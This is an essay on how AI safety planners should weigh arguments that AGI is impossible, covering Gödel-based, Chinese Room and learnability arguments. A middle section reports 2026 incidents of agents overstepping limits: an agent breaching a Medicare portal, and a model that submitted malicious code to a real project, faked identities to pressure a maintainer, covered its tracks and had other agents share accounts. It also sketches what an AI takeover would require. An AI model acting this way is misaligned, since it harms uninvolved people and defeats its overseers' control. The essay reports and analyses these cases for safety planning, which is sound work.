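# How AI safety planning should weigh arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible

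## The claim that AGI is impossible and why safety planners must weigh it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, at least as well as they do. Generality is the hard part. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who can play a game of chess, work out why the opponent has left the room angry and later use the scene in a novel. An AGI would have to do all of that. Researchers have repeatedly proposed the idea since the late 1940s, and several large companies now pursue it openly. Many people who expect them to succeed also expect danger, because a machine that matched people at every intellectual task would also match them at deception and weapons design. The field of AI safety tries to prevent such harm, and its funders include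 governments and charitable foundations.

Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can never exist. Suppose a foundation is considering a proposal to spend $20 million a year on preventing harm from AGI, and a respected scholar advises that the money will protect nobody because AGI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make this comparison in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). The foundation should spend the money on something else if the adviser is right, but following the advice would leave a real danger unaddressed if the adviser is wrong.

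The foundation's staff don't need to settle a dispute in mathematical logic that has run since 1961, and they can't, but they do need a view on how likely the adviser is to be right. Ignoring the argument also amounts to a view, and a poorly supported one. Landgrebe and Smith complain that writers who call AGI a mere engineering problem have not looked for mathematical obstacles and ruled them out. That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who has skipped that step. On the other side, it is hard to establish that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because the argument must hold against every method that anyone will ever invent.

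### Terms the arguments rely on

Most of the arguments borrow their vocabulary from the theory of computation, where a few ordinary-looking words have narrow meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | The standard mathematical model of a computer, which can carry out any step-by-step procedure | Long division by fixed rules on an endless strip of paper |
| Formal system | A fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check | Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers |
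| Computable | A Turing machine can get the right answer in every case, given unlimited time and memory | Whether a number is prime (by contrast, no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop) |
| Intractable | Solvable in theory, but only with resources that grow too fast with the size of the problem to be usable | Opening a lock with 100 on-off switches by trial alone: at a billion tries a second, up to 40 trillion years |
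| Learnable | A feasible number of examples is enough to find a program that does the task | Telling spam from ordinary email, given some thousands of labelled messages |

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) points out that a programming language such as Python, given unlimited time and memory, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Today's AI systems are programs in such languages, so they cannot compute anything that no Turing machine can compute. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argues that a machine can be described as a formal system. It has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so someone could in principle write the operations down as rules and the assumptions as axioms. The machine's output could then be read as a series of proofs.

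An uncomputable problem is one that no program solves. An intractable problem may have a program that solves it, but one too slow to be useful when the problem is large. A task is unlearnable if nobody can find a program for it by studying examples, even if a short, fast one exists. For example, a modern cipher is quick to run for anyone who has the key but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from the scrambled messages. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models (systems that produce text a piece at a time) by which of these barriers they invoke. A surprisingly large number are claims about learnability, even when they sound stronger. Guerzhoy also separates arguments that a task is beyond machines, which need a proof, from arguments that it may be, which are conjectures. A funder who hears the words "mathematically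 impossible" should ask whether the speaker has a proof or a conjecture.

### Impossible, not this way, not soon

People often run three claims together here, though they call for different responses.

The boldest claim is that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that logic, mathematics or physical law rules it out, however much time, money and skill people have. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make this claim without hedging in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They write that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult", and they apply the claim to every machine that anyone will ever build.

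A more modest claim is that current methods will not lead to AGI. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list by the research group AI Impacts with sources running to 2019, collects arguments for this claim. One is that training a system to human level would take more data than anyone could gather, and another is that existing techniques cannot build rich causal models of the world. AI Impacts uses "current methods" to mean known techniques with no qualitatively new ideas, so someone could accept every argument on the list and still expect a new idea to produce AGI next year.

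Some sceptics argue that AGI will not come soon, without saying that it is impossible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks guessed in 2018 that it would take hundreds of years, and pointed out that 99 years passed between Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves and their first detection. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page about AGI scepticism, doubted that it would happen "in the next couple of centuries".

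The claim that AGI is impossible has different consequences for planners than the claims that it is far off or that current methods won't produce it. If AGI is far off, a foundation can spend later, or spend now on slow work such as training researchers. If current methods won't produce AGI, it should be wary of safety techniques that fit only today's systems. Only impossibility would justify spending nothing on AGI at all, so that claim most needs testing.

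Claims that AGI is impossible vary in scope, even when they come from the same person. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem of building human-level AI by learning from data as "possible in principle but provably infeasible", and some of their 2024 conclusions concern only systems built within "the next few decades or so". By 2026, Iris van Rooij, a professor at Radboud University, was making a broader claim. In the university's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition, or even close, however astronomical the resources. For a planner, that is an impossibility claim, while the remark about decades is closer to "not soon". Even Landgrebe and Smith say only that nobody will ever have the equations and starting conditions needed to compute the workings of a brain, not that those workings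 would be uncomputable if someone did.

### Who holds the view

The oldest argument still made for the impossibility of AGI comes from logic. The British philosopher Lucas argued in 1961 that any consistent machine able to do arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truth that a person can see, so people can never, "not even in principle", have a mechanical model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of this argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he also claimed that consciousness must arise from quantum processes.

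In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI built on logical rules would fail because human thinking does not follow a logical pattern. His argument was originally against one method, logic-based AI, which was the main approach at the time. Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right, but they make a much broader claim and argue for it on different grounds.

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese messages by following a program's rules for matching symbols. The person does not understand the conversation, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand it either.

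Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts how a system as complex as the brain and nervous system will behave. They add that a computer can run only the models people can obtain, and conclude that AGI is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, but offer a proof that it is intractable to find a program that behaves even roughly like a human from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that they have instead proved that some unlearnable functions exist.

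The most recent case comes from the computer scientist Peter Denning. His book *Turing's Mistake* (2026) is about tacit knowledge, such as what a virtuoso violinist knows but cannot explain to a pupil. Denning argues that computers can process only what someone has encoded, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. The publisher's announcement gives his conclusion as "True human-level AI may be forever out of reach."

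### What they conclude for policy

These writers disagree sharply about what a government or a funder should do. Landgrebe and Smith gave their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. In the foreword they quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator, and answer it with one word, "Relax". They add that a significant fraction of the money going into advancing AI may be "money down the drain". That remark is more about research funding than safety spending, but it is easy to apply to a safety budget too. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* came close to doing so when it announced that machines would not surpass human intelligence, "not by 2025, not ever".

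Denning starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Networks of machines that fall short of human general intelligence could still cause severe problems, and Denning ranks that threat above a takeover by superintelligent machines. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is a further worry. If machines cannot pick up what people leave unsaid, this barrier to AGI may also make reliable alignment impossible.

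Van Rooij and colleagues instead want to discredit the claim that AGI is inevitable, and they call the systems that companies produce "decoys" that distort the scientific understanding of the mind. Their practical advice is mostly for fellow scientists. Van Rooij and Guest, for example, warn psychologists against using AI in place of human thinking in research. They do not tell governments to relax, and van Rooij and colleagues also object to AI companies' dependence on hidden, badly paid labour. Lucas's 1961 paper contains no policy, but safety planners should notice its concession that machines may one day do better than human minds in nearly all respects and still have the one weakness that the argument needs.

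Those who say only that AGI is remote are split too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that draws attention away from more immediate threats. Alfred Nordmann, another philosopher, treated ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Yet its members thought more research on understanding and verifying complex computer systems would be valuable, as the Alignment Forum also records. So a planner who accepts that AGI is impossible or distant still has to work out how much of the danger that removes.

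### How capable AI systems are now

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, alone or in teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing part of those companies' research, and this year proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith respond to such evidence by criticising benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They argue that test questions leak into the training data, so the scores overstate what a system can do. They also concede that a faulty test does not show that the ability is absent. Their objection has little force against the new theorems, because there was no existing proof to leak into the training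 data.

### The order of work

A planner should first state exactly what the argument rules out and what it leaves open. Otherwise the planner could easily assign a confident probability to the wrong claim, for instance by treating a case against present methods as a case against all machines. The next step is to test each premise in its strongest form against the best reply. The planner can then check the argument against how machines have actually performed, because several of these arguments imply that machines will fail at particular tasks, and machines have already attempted many of them.

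It makes sense to wait until after that to estimate the probability that AGI is impossible. Planners can then set the size of the safety budget based on that probability and on how much danger they think would remain if the argument were right. Last, they choose which safety work to fund, and some kinds are worth funding whether or not AGI is possible.

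## What each argument rules out, and whether that removes the danger

Planners can restate the conclusion of any impossibility argument as "no system of kind K can do T", where K is a class of machines and T is a task. They can then ask whether a dangerous system would have to belong to K, and whether it would have to do T to cause harm. If either answer is no, the danger remains even if the argument is correct.

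In Lucas's argument, K is every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, and T is proving one particular arithmetical truth, which is different for each machine. K is about as broad as it could be, but T hardly matters for safety, because a machine doesn't need that proof to break into a power company's network. Another argument claims that language models trained only on text cannot make long plans. This T matters a great deal, since serious harm usually takes planning, but K is narrow, and a developer can build a model outside it by training on more than text.

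T is often the harder of the two to define. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much time and computing power the system may use. "Human-level" is little better, because people differ so much and routinely fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large sums. A planner therefore needs to know which tasks a claim that "AGI is impossible" covers. T could be everything that at least one living person can do, or everything that a competent office worker can do, and a proof about the first might have no bearing on the second.

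Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every system, whether that system is an AGI. K here is the class of testing procedures, including a machine's tests of itself, so the theorem limits testing and leaves open whether AGI can exist. Majumdar infers that a machine could not improve itself by a method that relied on such certificates. It might still improve itself by trial and error. A planner who hoped for a perfect test of dangerous generality would have reason to worry more.

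Coverage is the share of the danger from advanced AI that would disappear if a given impossibility argument were right. It doesn't depend on whether the argument is actually right, so it can be high for a poor argument or zero for a theorem.

### Guerzhoy's five types

Both K and T depend on which kind of barrier the sceptic has in mind. Guerzhoy distinguishes five kinds and applies them to language models. The terms "uncomputable", "intractable" and "unlearnable" have the same meanings here as in the theory of computation.

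- **Uncomputable.** Guerzhoy puts the argument from Gödel's theorems here when someone makes it directly. Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843, that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do, arguably belongs here too.
- **Intractable.** The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thinking requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event changes. In its general form that problem is intractable.
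- **Unlearnable.** Van Rooij and colleagues' proof is of this type.
- **Not representable.** The model's structure has no room for the ability, however long the training. An n-gram model, which chooses each word by looking at a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add any two whole numbers that a user might give it. Guerzhoy reads "stochastic parrots", the phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues coined for language models in 2021, as a comparison with n-gram models.
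- **Not a computation at all.** Human-level language is the wrong kind of thing for a program to produce, so the attempt rests on a category error. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from the form of text cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

Guerzhoy divides only the first two types of argument into claims that a task *is* beyond machines and claims that it *may be*. Fodor's argument belongs with the "may be" claims, because he never claimed that people always solve the frame problem exactly, and a machine wouldn't need to either. A planner has no reason to stop at those two types, because claims that something is unlearnable can also be conjectures, and they aren't always labeled as such.

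Even the arguments that Guerzhoy could state mathematically were far from provable. Cognitive science does not yet describe the relevant human abilities precisely enough for a proof. Theorems about intractability also usually concern the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. For example, drawing up a university timetable is intractable in the worst case, but universities do it every year.

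Many of the arguments also reduce to claims about learnability. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that human-level ability needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, and that language models have none. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including a world model, so the dispute is over whether a network would learn one from text. Guerzhoy's finding depends partly on his own rule of interpretation, because by default he classifies any claim that a language model lacks some mechanism as a claim about learnability. The finding is still useful to planners, because what a network can learn always depends on the training method and the quantity of data. Developers can change both, and LeCun's paper itself proposes a different design of machine.

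### A worked case: Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* was aimed at a program by the AI researcher Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with further rules for which symbols to send back. The people outside regard the second batch as a story, the third as questions about it, and the symbols he returns as answers. Once the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

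The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes two conclusions of Searle's argument. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot make it really understand. The broad one is that minds are not computer-like systems but result from biological processes, which a computer can at best simulate. Searle was therefore attacking strong AI, his term for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that he contrasted this with weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought, but that these simulations are useful for studying the mind, much as simulations are for studying the weather.

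The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. On this view, the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, made up of the person, the rules and the sheets of paper, does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still would not understand Chinese. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer succeeds, but a safety planner does not need to settle the question.

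In Searle's argument, K is every computer, in so far as it works by running a program, and T is understanding. Searle grants that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's. Suppose the people outside stop asking about stories and ask for a letter that will persuade a bank clerk to reveal a password. By following the rules, Searle would produce the letter without knowing what it was, and it would work on the clerk as well as one by a fluent fraudster. AGI is defined here by which tasks a machine can do, so Searle's argument, even if it is sound, does not show that AGI is impossible, and its coverage is zero.

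A simulation can cause harm when its output is used outside the computer. The rain in a weather model stays inside, so it makes nobody wet, but an employer can use the result of a simulated calculation to pay wages, and a simulated fraudster can send real letters. The storm example therefore doesn't show that a simulated mind would be harmless. Nor would a lack of understanding, and therefore of any desire for power, necessarily stop a machine from gaining power. A chess program doesn't want to win in Searle's sense, but it can still beat human players.

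Someone could also argue that a machine without understanding must eventually make telltale mistakes, but that is a claim about behaviour and needs its own evidence. Bender and Koller made a claim of this kind in the same paper as their claim about meaning. They predicted that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could. Guerzhoy classes that prediction as a claim about learnability and suggests that the success of GPT-3, the next model in the series, may have refuted it. Correct arithmetic could not refute the claim about meaning, because that claim is not about behaviour. A planner therefore cannot use it to infer what a machine will do.

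### The coverage of the main arguments

The same two questions give a rough estimate of each remaining argument's coverage. Guerzhoy did not classify Landgrebe and Smith or Denning, so the types beside their names are only the closest fit.

| Argument | Type of barrier | Machines covered (K) | Task ruled out (T) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorems (Lucas, Penrose) | Uncomputable | Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic | Proving one arithmetical truth, different for each machine | Almost none |
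| Physics beyond computation (Penrose) | Not a computation that a Turing machine can carry out | Ordinary computers, but perhaps not machines that use the same physics as the brain | Conscious understanding | Low, unless harmful acts require such understanding |
| Complexity of the brain (Landgrebe and Smith) | Closest to unlearnable | Every computer | Matching people across the full range of intellectual tasks | Possibly high for takeover by machines, low for accidents and misuse |
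| Tacit knowledge (Denning) | Closest to not representable | Every machine that works on encoded data | Tasks that need knowledge nobody can put into words | Low, perhaps below zero |
| Intractability of learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Unlearnable | Systems that developers build by learning from examples of human behaviour | Behaving even roughly like a person | Moderate at most |
| Chinese Room (Searle) | Not a computation at all | Every computer, in so far as it runs a program | Understanding | None |

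Lucas's and Searle's arguments show that an argument with a wide K doesn't necessarily cover the danger. Van Rooij and colleagues' result has a narrower K, and ruling out its T removes less danger than it seems to, because a system that behaved nothing like a person could still be very good at finding flaws in software. If the proof holds, it removes the danger from machines that acquire a full set of human abilities by imitation, but not from machines that get a smaller set of abilities in some other way.

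### Harm from machines that fall short of AGI

Denning bases both his scepticism and his alarm on the premise that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* reports his further claim that artificial neural networks will develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people cannot read. He expects networks of AI agents to solve problems in ways that look alien to us and to have different concerns from ours. An overseer could then neither fully convey an intention to the machines nor check how they had interpreted it. The coverage of Denning's argument could therefore fall below zero, because if he is right, human-level machines will not arrive, but the machines that do will be harder to control than most people assume.

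Denning is making a forecast, but there is already some evidence from 2026. In June, researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had an agent use the internet to research public spending on medicine. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried different techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing TechCrunch, dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity", and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a general mailbox.

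Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. The model was also for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But the agent had been given a harmless task, and it needed only one skill to break into the portal. It could have done so without any of the kinds of tacit knowledge on Denning's list.

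The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw more elaborate behavior in July. In a hacking exercise, it had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

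In the worst case, Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintain a real open-source software project, submitted malicious code to it and invented several online identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes another agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It offered to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Other agents found the messages and used what it had left.

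AISI's set-up made such behaviour more likely. It had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking, had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and had set nearly impossible tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously, because agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this. They disagree about whom or what to blame, but that doesn't affect whether the impossibility arguments cover these agents. Nor would any proof about AGI remove Mitchell's greater worry, that people will deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm.

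Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools to see whether better information would have stopped it. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, although the gap between their answers and actions varied with the wording of the question.

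AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Searle would have said the agent never understood anything, but the maintainer had to deal with the malicious code and false identities either way. Anyone who believes AGI is impossible must accept that neither system was an AGI, and therefore that machines short of AGI can deceive strangers and break into government websites.

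### Whether the worst outcomes need general competence

A sceptic can accept all of this and still point out that the agents did little damage. Many people who fund AI safety worry most about machines taking control away from humanity or killing everyone, and either would be much harder than getting into a statistics portal. A system that tried to take over would face governments, armies and companies that resisted and adapted. It would have to get money and hardware, hide its plans for months or years, win over or coerce people with conflicting interests, and cope with unforeseen events. Its opponents would look for weaknesses, and if it couldn't handle unfamiliar social situations, they would deliberately put it in them.

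On this view, an argument that proved a lasting gap in machines' abilities would rule out the worst outcomes, even if accidents and break-ins continued. Suppose a foundation attributes 90 per cent of the danger to takeover and extinction. An argument that ruled out both would then have a coverage of 90 per cent, regardless of how many portals the agents broke into. Landgrebe and Smith's advice to relax makes most sense as a version of this reasoning. Denning's position is also compatible with it, since he ranks takeover by superintelligent machines below the threat from less capable ones.

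This reasoning holds only if the machine lacks an ability that a takeover requires. A takeover needs only some of the abilities that an AGI would have, and human dictators have taken power despite being bad at many things. Opponents could not exploit a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence or to know how a violinist feels during a performance. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does better here than Lucas's, because they deny that machines can have the whole range of human ability. They would still need to show that the abilities machines lack include one that a takeover requires.

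A machine might also get help with whatever it lacked. People have tacit knowledge and ordinary social sense, and a machine could pay them, deceive them or find some who shared its aims. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to get a human maintainer to approve its code, and agents picked up accounts that another agent had left for them. A proof that no machine can do T alone therefore doesn't rule out a machine doing T with human help.

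A small group of people could also cause extinction without a machine takeover, by using a system with specialised skill in biology to design a pathogen and supplying the planning and judgement themselves. Arguments against AGI have no bearing on this danger, so the foundation has to separate it from the danger of machines acting alone before estimating coverage. If it attributes a third of its 90 per cent to people who would use AI to kill on a vast scale, coverage falls to 60 per cent, and it falls further if machines could recruit the help they need.

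## Testing the argument from Gödel's theorems

Lucas's argument has one advantage over the other impossibility arguments, since it starts from theorems nobody disputes. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that no formal system of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. The dispute is about the premises that Lucas, and later Penrose, added to Gödel's theorems. Those premises are easy to overlook without an exact statement of what Gödel proved.

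### The two theorems

Both theorems apply to any formal system F whose axioms a computer can list and which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Multiplication matters here. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, notes that addition alone has a complete set of axioms, which prove or disprove every sentence about it. With multiplication included, two limits apply:

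- First incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove a certain arithmetical sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence of F. If F is also ω-consistent, F cannot disprove G(F) either.
- Second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency.

An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0, 1, 2 and every other number each lack it. The logician Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that a system can neither prove nor disprove if the system is consistent.

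To construct G(F), Gödel first gave every formula and every proof in F a code number, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. A computer can check by arithmetic whether m is the code of a proof of the formula with code n, and F can express this relation. Gödel used it to write a formula Prov(n), which is true when F has a proof of the formula with code n.

The next step makes a sentence refer to itself. For a formula with code n and a blank x, diag(n) is the code of the sentence produced by filling the blank with n. Suppose the formula "not Prov(diag(x))" has code g. Filling its blank with g gives the sentence "not Prov(diag(g))", which we call G(F). By the definition of diag, diag(g) is the code of G(F) itself. So G(F) is true exactly when F has no proof of G(F).

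Suppose F proved G(F). The proof would have a code that F could check by calculation, so F would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. But that statement is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F), which means G(F) is true.

This reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

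Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), but set theory can. In set theory, one can define the set of whole numbers and show that every axiom of PA is true of them. PA's rules derive only true statements from true statements, so every theorem of PA is also true of the whole numbers. Since "0 = 1" is false, PA never proves it. A computer can check the formal version of this proof line by line, and a computer that lists the theorems of set theory will eventually print Con(PA).

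Proving Con(PA) takes much less than set theory. The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) that second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of whole numbers as well as the numbers themselves, can prove it. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on, though no system in the sequence can prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorems therefore give a different unprovable sentence for each system, but no sentence that is unprovable in all of them.

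### Lucas's argument step by step

Lucas reasons roughly as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. A machine that fully modelled the mind would be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, such a machine cannot produce G(F).
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
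5. The person can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the machine is not a full model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas anticipated the obvious objection that a programmer could make the machine construct its own Gödel sentence, accept it as a new axiom and repeat, since the construction is routine. He replied that the improved machine is a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. He is right, and this holds even if the machine gains infinitely many axioms, provided that some finite rule generates them.

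But a person who followed a fixed method for outdoing machines would give contradictory answers. Cheng sets out the proof. Suppose the method supplies, for every consistent machine, a sentence which that machine never produces. Since the method is fixed, some machine could print all of its answers. If those answers were consistent, the method would have to supply a sentence missing from that machine's output, yet every sentence the method supplies is in that output. The answers must therefore contradict one another. Lucas could say that people follow no fixed method when they outdo machines, but that is the conclusion he set out to prove.

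### Whether people can see that the Gödel sentence is true

Most critics have attacked the claim that a person can see that G(F) is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. A person can do more than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorems don't provide that knowledge.

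It can be very hard to find out whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner's 2018 example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018 the hypothesis had been neither proved nor disproved, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

A defender of Lucas could answer that an ideal mind with unlimited time could always tell whether a system is consistent. Cheng shows that no Turing machine can do this, so a mind that could would surpass every machine. The defender has therefore assumed the conclusion, as Koellner points out.

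The difficulty grows with the size of the machine. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system capturing human reasoning might be as complex as the brain and look nothing like a short list of axioms. It could be a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. A result in logic shows that some set of axioms and rules matches the network's answers, or at least everything that follows from them. But one of those rules might be about as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was valid.

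Lucas knew that his argument needed the machine to be consistent. He argued that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system, so people can still argue informally that they are consistent. He wrote that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and that they can resolve to give up contradictions whenever they find them. If a machine really models a person's mind, it is as consistent as the person, so the person can conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

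Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, conceded that he could have used a theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to machines. He chose Gödel's largely because it gave him a sentence that people could recognise as true. But by his own defence, a person can assert the Gödel sentence only after learning that the machine in question models his or her own mind.

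### Being a machine without knowing which one

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which machine. Such a person could know how to construct a Gödel sentence for any program but not know which program is their own, or could be shown their own program and fail to recognise it.

Lucas pictured the debate as a game. The defender of mechanism must propose a definite machine, "one he can specify, and will stick to", and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. But mechanism is the thesis that *some* machine matches the mind, and that could be true even if nobody could ever specify the machine. If Lucas won every time, he would show only that nobody can both correctly identify the machine and know that it is sound.

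Koellner formalises this reply. His assumptions about an idealised human mind are as generous to Lucas as he can make them. The mind knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It draws every inference, knows only truths, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. He adds ordinary arithmetic and standard principles about truth. He then reports which forms of mechanism are compatible with these assumptions, using theorems by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson.

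| Claim about the idealised mind's mathematical output | Compatible with Koellner's assumptions? |
|---|---|
| It matches the output of some Turing machine | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that it matches the output of some Turing machine | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine whose output the mind knows to match its own | No (Reinhardt) |

These results show that nobody can disprove mechanism from these assumptions alone, though they do not show that the mind is a machine. A defender of Lucas must therefore add a premise, and Koellner finds none that would help in the writings of Lucas or in Penrose's first book on the subject. A planner who meets a new version of the argument can ask its author what the extra premise is.

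### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1950 paper discussing Gödel's theorem, Alan Turing pointed out that people also get answers wrong, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was claiming only that people are different from machines, not that they are superior. To show this, he needs to outdo only the machine that someone has proposed.

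Turing's remark about mistakes raises a harder problem, because Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove every statement, because anything follows from a contradiction, whereas people accept some statements and reject others. He compared human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than its normal operation. He also considered a machine that hides its contradictions by a rule, such as discarding the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought such a rule arbitrary, because a reasoner cannot accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another just to avoid a contradiction.

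This is a fair defence of people, but it works equally well for machines. A program that prints statements need not print everything that follows from them, so it can give one false answer without giving all the others. If human errors are malfunctions in an otherwise consistent mind, a machine's errors can be malfunctions too.

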